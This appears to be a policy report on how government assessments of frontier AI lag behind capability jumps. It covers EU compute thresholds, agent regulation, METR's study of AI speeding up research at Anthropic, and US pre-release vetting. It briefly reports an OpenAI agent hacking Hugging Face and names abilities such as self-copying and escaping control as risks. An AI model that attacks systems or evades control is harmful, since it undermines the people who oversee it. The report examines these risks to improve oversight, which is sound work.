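| SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million | A state agency could have changed the 10^26 from 2027 | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |

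Article 51 of the Act instructs the Commission to amend the EU's threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and the Commission doesn't need a new law from Parliament to do so. Reuel and Undheim are therefore mistaken when they criticise the EU for fixing the figure without any provision to revise it. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk group. Bommasani and colleagues note that it may consider test results, for instance, or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and that a panel of scientists can alert it to models the threshold misses.

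So the EU had a way to deal with R1, while California would need a new law. But more than two years after the release of o1-preview, the Commission has not changed its figure. It might have good reasons, since raising the figure would exempt some models from their duties and lowering it would burden companies whose models are harmless. Still, slow legislation doesn't explain this delay, because the Commission has the power to update the figure itself.

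### Do laws need to mention agents?

None of the adopted laws was written mainly with agents in mind, but defenders of broad wording don't see this as a gap. Xinhua reports in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) that the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to deal with risks from cyberattacks and loss of human control. Those duties apply whether the model answers questions or operates a computer. In an explanatory passage, legislators also listed tool use and models that copy themselves as sources of risk. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may even cover models a company never releases to the public, which matters for a restricted model like Mythos Preview.

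Broad wording has already been useful, because it let the Commission question AI companies after an incident involving an agent without needing a law about agents. In July 2026, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, an AI agent from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

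Critics reply that a legal duty can apply to agents but suit them poorly. Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. This helps someone chatting with a bot, but not someone whose files an agent deletes without any conversation. Testing has a similar problem. Ansari points out that an agent's abilities can come from the surrounding software as much as from the model. The developer who tests the model may therefore not be the company that later gives it tools, memory and access to a bank account.

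The 2026 amendments make that division more important. The Commission's AI Office now supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the model. If a different company builds an agent on the model, national authorities generally still supervise the agent. OpenAI's own agent and a start-up's agent could therefore have different supervisors even if both run on the same model.

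The critics seem to have the better case on prevention, and the defenders on what happens after an accident. A general duty to control risks lets an authority demand answers, but it doesn't specify how a company should test an agent beforehand or which permissions to withhold from it. These details belong in codes and standards, which are easier to change than laws, and the EU is behind on them. In November 2026, more than three and a half years after Auto-GPT, a forum that advises the Commission was discussing agents as one of two possible topics for future work. Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for limiting risks and permissions when AI is used.

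European experts had suspected that wording would matter less than enforcement. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a *Policy Delphi*, a survey in several rounds that brings out disagreements among experts instead of forcing a consensus. Of the 203 people invited in 2024, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. In the first, 81% thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Thirty-four percent thought the Act's risk-based approach was likely to stay suitable as general-purpose AI improved, 24% thought this unlikely, and the rest were neutral.

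In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked what would be important for keeping European regulation up to date. Only 18 people answered. Of these, 15 (84%) said it was important to have enough resources for enforcement, 14 (78%) to update the rules through secondary legislation, and 11 (61%) to define AI in a technology-neutral way. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under a regulator's supervision, ranked last of the six options, with 9 people (50%). The panel was informed but included very few people from industry, and it answered before o1-preview came out. One participant objected that regulation exists to set values that technology must adapt to, so it need not respond to every invention.

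Later events fit the panel's first choice. When the EU's powers over frontier models took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In their amendments, legislators had told the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff and money. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers pointed out that the strictest duties still depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computation a company has used.

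## Have official assessments taken in AI that does AI research?

Governments mostly test AI models and apply laws to them around the time of release. But a company can use a model to build its successor before outsiders have heard of either, so officials who watch only for releases will learn late that research has sped up.

### How AI could shorten the time between jumps

AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments on expensive computers and deciding what to try next. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and running a growing share of the experiments. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI agents have automated most of a company's research once the company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

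A model that speeds up AI research brings the next model closer, and that model may speed up research again. Even if the pace of progress doubled only once, official documents would be much more out of date. An ability that used to double every six months would double every three, so during the nine-month average lag of a yearly document it would grow 8-fold instead of 2.8-fold.

AI would have to speed up the researchers by much more than two to double the pace overall. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose these contribute c and m to the yearly rate of progress. If the total doubles while computing power grows no faster than before, the contribution of better methods has to rise from m to

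2(c + m) − c = 2m + c

which is 2 + c/m times the old figure. That is 3 if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much as computing power.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress on methods grows only with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

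### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can finish, published the first detailed outside study of AI that does AI research in November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

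The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

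Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but it couldn't publish its main reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone with only the public models could argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models rule that out, though they may still fit a jump combined with faster progress. dprkay (2026), in the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate matched the data quite well.

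### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as the old pace would have brought in two, and if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidential version of the same report put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the numbers in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed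 the threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might recognise a large acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

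Zinner found no separate announcement, so one of the most important statements a company has made about this capability reached the US government in a filing with the securities regulator, whose job is to protect investors.

### What OpenAI's figures add

On 22 November OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Researchers call the error *pretraining loss*:

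loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each correct token, and N is the number of tokens. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its loss is lower. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

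A less dramatic explanation, which gw argues for in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Catching up would produce the same bend in the graph without any help from AI. The wider capability indices don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output when they answer.

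Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss also leaves out the later training that turns a model into a reasoning model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A government that tracked only pretraining loss would have missed reasoning models.

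### What official documents contain

The table sorts official documents by what they contain about AI doing AI research. "Silence" means that a search found nothing on the subject, though it may have missed something.

| Document | Published | What it contains on AI research by AI | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Memorandum on AI | 24 October 2024 | An order to test whether models can automate the development of other dangerous models | Mention |
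| British and American institutes, test of o1 | 18 December 2024 | Scores for improving machine-learning programs | Substantive assessment, of one skill |
| International AI Safety Report, first full edition | 29 January 2025 | AI development, in a list of abilities that could help AI escape control | Mention |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 10 July 2025 | Automating AI research, in a list of abilities that developers should consider when looking for serious risks | Mention |
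| America's AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Nothing found | Silence |
| AI Security Institute, Trends Report | 18 December 2025 | Success rates on long software tasks | Substantive assessment, of one skill |
| International AI Safety Report, second full edition | 3 February 2026 | Faster progress by 2030 if AI speeds up AI research, as one of several possibilities | Mention |
| UK National Risk Register | 14 July 2026 | Nothing found | Silence |
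| UN scientific panel | – | Nothing found | Silence |

Officials were early to name the danger of AI that does AI research. The American memorandum came out about a year before METR thinks progress at Anthropic sped up, and the o1 test followed 55 days after the memorandum. In an explanatory passage of the AI Act, EU legislators had also listed models that train other models as a source of risk.

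We found no official document that estimates how much AI is speeding up research at any company. The tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart show whether a model has some of the skills a researcher needs. In December 2024, o1 did about as well as the best older model at improving machine-learning programs, so there was little reason for alarm at the time. These tests can't show how many copies of a model a company is running, what the copies are used for, or whether they helped the company produce its next model sooner.

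### Why this jump is hard to see

The speed-up is a property of a company rather than of a model, so to measure it METR needed data on training computation, staffing, internal models and how employees use them. Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the American and British institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track the models that companies used in their own research. They recommended continuous testing of internal models and interviews with technical staff. METR did something close to this at Anthropic a year and a half later.

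This kind of assessment doesn't require a large organisation. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, far fewer than the 36 in the European Commission's evaluation unit. Access is harder to get, and Anthropic gave it to METR voluntarily. Some governments may have more information than they publish. METR works with AISI and advises the EU's AI Office, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, which the public can't read. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that information about AI's risks has come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

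Relying on a company's own account is risky even when its conclusion is right. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, partly because of later evidence, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

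Redaction also limits what officials can publish. A substantive assessment has to report evidence, and a government that saw METR's unredacted findings might have to leave that evidence out for the same commercial reasons. Its published assessment would then only mention AI that does AI research, however much officials knew. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would at least give legislators the full report.

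A model that automates research is also less obviously dangerous than one that can hack. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that such a model may do no direct harm and still lead to a successor that does. A risk register built around emergencies has no obvious category for this indirect risk.

### When does the clock start?

No release marks the start of this capability jump, so the table gives several possible starting points. Each lag is a minimum because no official assessment of the speed-up was found.

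| Starting point | Date | Lag by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at Anthropic speeds up, by METR's estimate | October 2025 | More than 13 months |
| Anthropic starts using Mythos Preview internally | 24 February 2026 | More than 284 days |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | More than 242 days |
| Anthropic releases a model of the same class for general use | 9 June 2026 | More than 179 days |
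| METR publishes its assessment | 5 November 2026 | More than 30 days |
| Anthropic says it has met its threshold | 10 November 2026 | More than 25 days |

Counting from internal use instead of general release adds 105 days to the delay. dprkay puts the current trend in METR's graph at 29 points a year, so 105 days is about 8 points of progress. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, 8 points is roughly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart.

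Assessments that looked fast also look slower when the delay is counted from the developer's first use of the model. AISI published its test of Mythos Preview's hacking ability at most 23 days after the announcement, but up to 65 days after Anthropic began using the model. For hacking, counting from the announcement is often fairer, because outsiders could not attack anyone with a model they didn't have. For AI research, counting from first internal use is better, because the model can speed up its developer's work from that day.

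### Is official caution a delay or a judgement?

METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, whose answers can usually be checked by a computer or against a marking scheme. Much of research is less well specified, because someone has to choose a question, notice that an experiment is misleading and decide when to give up. An official could therefore accept that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising twice as fast and still doubt that its research as a whole has sped up as much.

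Figures from inside the companies don't settle this. In July METR (2026) reviewed several of them. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in merged lines of code with Mythos, and staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain. But 4 of 18 people surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. METR thought it was hard to tell from all this how much research had sped up. Thomas Kwa of METR has also argued that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, though some colleagues disagree with his analysis.

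A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, while the other half stays the same. The whole job then goes only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

times as fast, and even instant coding could not push the figure past 2. Cotra's estimate of about ten is possible only if AI also speeds up much of the other half. Whether it does is probably the most useful thing an official investigation could find out.

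Well-informed people had also expected less. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predictions) gave median estimates of only 20.5% and 18%, respectively, for the chance of a threefold acceleration, even if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. It would be unfair to fault the February 2026 International AI Safety Report for treating a large acceleration as one possibility among several.

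Governments have had only about a month to write a careful response to the findings METR and Anthropic published in November. Their earlier silence on the size of the speed-up is hard to interpret as a judgement on the evidence. An official body that had examined the evidence and found it weak could have said so, as METR did about Anthropic's survey, but none appears to have done this in public. Cautious officials also had little to examine until the companies let METR or a government look inside.

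## Why did some bodies keep up while others trailed?

The five plausible causes of delay are lack of access, the publication calendar, technical staff, the standard of evidence that writers demand, and politics. Lack of access probably explains why no government has published an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. But it can't explain why the UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis left out AI agents in July 2025, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been publishing tests of them for fourteen months.

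### How much of each delay was avoidable?

A rough way to separate the causes of a delay is to compare it with how long the same body, or a similar one, took to do comparable work. Any difference must come from something other than the difficulty of the work.

| Document and subject | Delay (days) | What was possible (days) | Difference (days) | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis, list of AI's abilities | 622 (age of its source) | 160, using the first full International AI Safety Report | 462 | Choice of sources |
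| CAISI, test of DeepSeek-R1 | 253 | 40, its time for DeepSeek's V3.1 | 213 | Nobody had made it a priority |
| NIST, Generative AI Profile, after GPT-4 | 500 | 270, the time President Biden's order allowed | 230 | Waiting for an instruction |
| Next US threat assessment, Claude Mythos Preview | 345, if it comes out on 18 March 2027 | 23, AISI's time at most | 322 | Calendar |

The comparison is unfair to the slower bodies, because AISI tested one model while a threat assessment has to cover the whole world, and CAISI tested V3.1 with methods it had already set up for R1. Still, the most likely cause of delay is different for each of the four documents. The publication schedule explains nearly all of the delay in the American threat assessment. It explains very little of how dated the British analysis was, since that document was still being updated with policy news two weeks before publication.

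AISI and the National Risk Register belong to the same government, so a change of ruling party can't explain why the register was slower. AISI assessed Mythos Preview within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement. The register came out after 98 days and contained no scenario in which an AI agent acts on its own. Ministers announced work on such incidents only after 188 days.

If the writers had to finish the register's text three months before publication, their deadline fell a week after the announcement. The time needed for clearance could therefore explain why they did not use AISI's results on Mythos Preview. But it would not explain overlooking agents or loss of control, because by then companies had been selling agents for well over a year and the science department already had scenarios for loss of control. Access was not the problem either, because AISI shares its findings within government.

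The standard of evidence explains more. AISI can publish a single test result, whereas a register entry needs a scenario with a likelihood and an impact, and the register's writers seem to want a real incident before they add one. NIST could respond to the lattice results within three days partly because a computer had already checked the proofs, which isn't possible for a claim about the likelihood of a runaway agent.

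### Staff and money

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, including former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, according to AI Directory's *UK AI Security Institute model for government AI testing*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts that at about an eighth of the British budget, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million.

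CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute now fills in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

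Money can't fully explain the delays, though. CAISI tested V3.1 quickly on its small budget, and METR studied Anthropic with very few people. A small team can assess a model quickly if it already has the tests, the access and permission to publish. More staff probably matter most for coverage, since a small team has to choose which models and dangers to leave out.

The Pentagon is a starker example. Its office for promoting what it calls Responsible AI, meaning AI that is safe, trustworthy and lawful, had filled just three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported this figure from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The audit, published on 14 October, also states that the department had reported 378 AI uses by that February. That is 126 for each filled post,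 although the armed services do much of the work themselves.

The Pentagon council that coordinates responsible AI work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). During those months, OpenAI released Operator and ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic released Claude Code. Officials told auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department said a meeting would have helped with problems they had during that period. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to define how the council works and to address a staffing problem.

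These findings are about how the Pentagon oversees its own use of AI, so they don't measure an assessment lag. But they show that setting up an office doesn't guarantee that anyone is doing its job. In January 2026, the department issued a strategy that puts speed first, when the office was presumably as short-staffed as it was in February.

### When politicians decide what gets published

Political priorities can speed up or delay an assessment. CAISI published its test of DeepSeek's models 69 days after the White House told it to study Chinese AI. The American threat assessment stopped covering AI-made disinformation while the technology kept improving.

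CAISI is the clearest case of a body that trailed. The American and British institutes jointly published their test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Hsiao (2026) reported on 10 June 2026, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The halt was not quite complete, since CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July, but by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

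If the reports are right, the American centre lost permission to publish but kept its testers. The lag measured from its publications can then grow indefinitely, even if officials know as much as before. Some people quoted by ABC News hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more prominence and money. Others fear that the White House will alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Both could happen, and neither would necessarily lead the centre to publish more.

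### How governments get models before release

In Britain, early access depends on developers' goodwill, since Parliament has passed no law requiring them to hand over a model. AISI asks for access, tests the model and usually publishes its results, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The American system also started with promises. Under President Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new testing institute, and NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* still lists voluntary agreements with companies among the centre's tasks. President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026, 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. His order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, works in stages:

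1. Agencies set up a secret benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of secret government networks, uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
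4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use the model early to secure important systems.

News reports, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), described the order as allowing up to a month of vetting before public release. Under the order's text, however, the month ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The order doesn't specify what happens if the testers find something alarming, and it states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

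The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the main decision to the NSA, whose staff know a lot about hacking and are used to keeping secrets. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST.

The 30 days were a compromise, as a draft from May had allowed up to 90, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Less than two weeks before he signed the final version, Trump had called off a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could cost America its technological lead. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports the fear that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and help China overtake the United States.

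That fear soon looked reasonable. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to Trump, describes the events. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. A company that has seen a competitor forced to withdraw its models will find it hard to treat a government request as optional.

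Outsiders know little about how the system has worked since then. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials met their 1 August deadline but would not say what the framework contains or when companies would use it. The text is seven pages long and dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). These details emerged because the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement mentioned in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

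Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework might even stop developers from sharing models with other governments. That would lengthen the British lag too, although the framework evidently did not stop AISI from getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The order could make the NSA's lag negative, because its staff may know what a model can do before anyone outside the company uses it. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But a small hospital could use a model for defence without seeing the government's assessment of it.

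The European Commission had to negotiate for access to Mythos. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 June. That was 55 days after Mythos was announced and at least a month after AISI had published its test. Since August the Commission has had the legal power to demand access. China's compulsory reviews of public chatbots mostly concern what the chatbots might say.

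### The case for waiting

In announcing a preliminary report by its new scientific panel on AI, the United Nations (2026) said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The International AI Safety Report calls this the *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts early may get stuck with a useless or harmful measure, while one that waits for proof may let people get hurt.

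A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the harm that early action would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Early action is worthwhile on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + H)

If the harm is nine times the cost, a 10% chance of danger is enough to act. If the two are equal, officials should wait until the danger is more likely than not. Nobody has reliable numbers for H or C in AI, so the formula can't settle an argument, but it shows why two sensible people can read the same test result and disagree about what to do.

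H also depends on how much defenders could still do if they started later. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that Mythos was fairly easy to handle because a few weeks' head start might have been enough to find and fix flaws. Vaccines, protective equipment and systems for spotting new diseases take far longer to prepare. Evidence of the same quality could therefore justify waiting when the risk is hacking but acting at once when it is biological.

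The best argument for deliberately waiting begins with the problems of early rules. China's first draft on generative AI was partly unworkable, and reasoning models soon undermined the EU's computation threshold. Companies, lawyers and officials also come to depend on rules, which makes bad ones hard to remove. Waiting does little harm if the danger develops slowly or if existing law already covers the damage.

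Some people want governments to wait much longer. The investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, have dismissed most of these dangers as hypothetical. Leicht and Phillips-Robins agree with them that restraint can be the best response to a new technology. But even Sacks conceded that the hacking risk from Mythos was "more on the real side".

I think the case is strong for laws but weak for assessments, because a test report isn't binding and can be corrected a month later.

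### Was any official alarm premature?

Clear examples of officials raising false alarms are hard to find. If false alarms were common, they would be a good reason to slow officials down. The best candidate is the American action against Mythos and Fable in June, which officials reversed by the end of the month. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the government was responding to a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed was present in many openly available models. If Anthropic was right, the ban did little to stop attackers and took a useful tool away from defenders.

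The worry behind the ban has proved better founded than the ban itself, because Britain's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. The mistake seems to have been acting hastily against a real danger, rather than raising a false alarm.

Official warnings in 2024 about AI-made disinformation are another possible false alarm. The American threat assessment later dropped the subject, but it gave no evidence that the warnings had been wrong. The shortage of known false alarms is only weak support for going faster, because agencies rarely admit that a warning was needless, and cautious agencies seldom issue warnings early enough to be proved wrong.

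### What would shorten the lag?

The simplest remedy is to publish more often, as the International AI Safety Report did with its Key Updates. By the calendar formula, a yearly document with a three-month freeze is 9 months behind on average. If it comes out every six months with the same freeze, the average falls to

3 + 6/2 = 6 months

and the longest wait falls from 15 months to 9. With AISI's February estimate that hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, current models would be able to do tasks about 2.4 times as long as the document implies, instead of 3.8 times. The gain comes at a price, because half of each six-month cycle would now go on clearance. Cutting the freeze to one month as well would bring the average down to 4 months. Neither change helps if the writers keep citing a list of abilities from 2023.

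A government could also start a review when a model passes a test, rather than on a fixed schedule. For example, it could revise the register's cyber scenarios as soon as any model takes over AISI's simulated company network, which Mythos Preview did in April. If the test took 23 days and production three months, planners would have had new scenarios by early August at the latest. The last two editions of the register were eighteen months apart, which, with a three-month freeze, gives an average lag of twelve months.

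The American order comes close to this idea. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) welcomes it for creating a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But the benchmark is secret, so a local council can't tell when a model has crossed that threshold. Triggers also work only for dangers that someone has built a test for, and they need regular replacement, as AISI discovered when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest range in every run.

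Requiring developers to report new abilities when they first use a model internally would let officials start assessing them earlier. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview for 42 days before announcing it, so such a rule could have given the government up to six more weeks. For AI that does AI research, which has no release date, officials could gain many months.

A duty to report would also fix a bad incentive. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that after the June ban, executives who find a dangerous ability in their next model may hesitate to mention it. But the reports would need trustworthy evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rely on tests by the companies themselves or evaluators they choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund the testers. That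 would make the evidence more trustworthy but add some time to every test.

The UN panel addresses a different problem, which is that some countries have no laboratory to test AI models. Its 40 members come from every region, and it published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 85 days after the Mythos announcement. The first full report is due in 2027, and the panel will also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects as AI develops. Britain will probably learn little about new models from the panel that AISI doesn't already know. Countries without a laboratory could benefit much more, provided their planners read the briefs as they appear instead of waiting for the full report.

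These remedies do little to shorten the step from assessment to action. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took 44 months from the ministers' first agreed text to enforcement. If a yearly assessment with a nine-month lag had to come first, the total would be 53 months, and half-yearly assessments would reduce that to 50. The United States issued an order 56 days after the announcement of Mythos, once the president wanted one.
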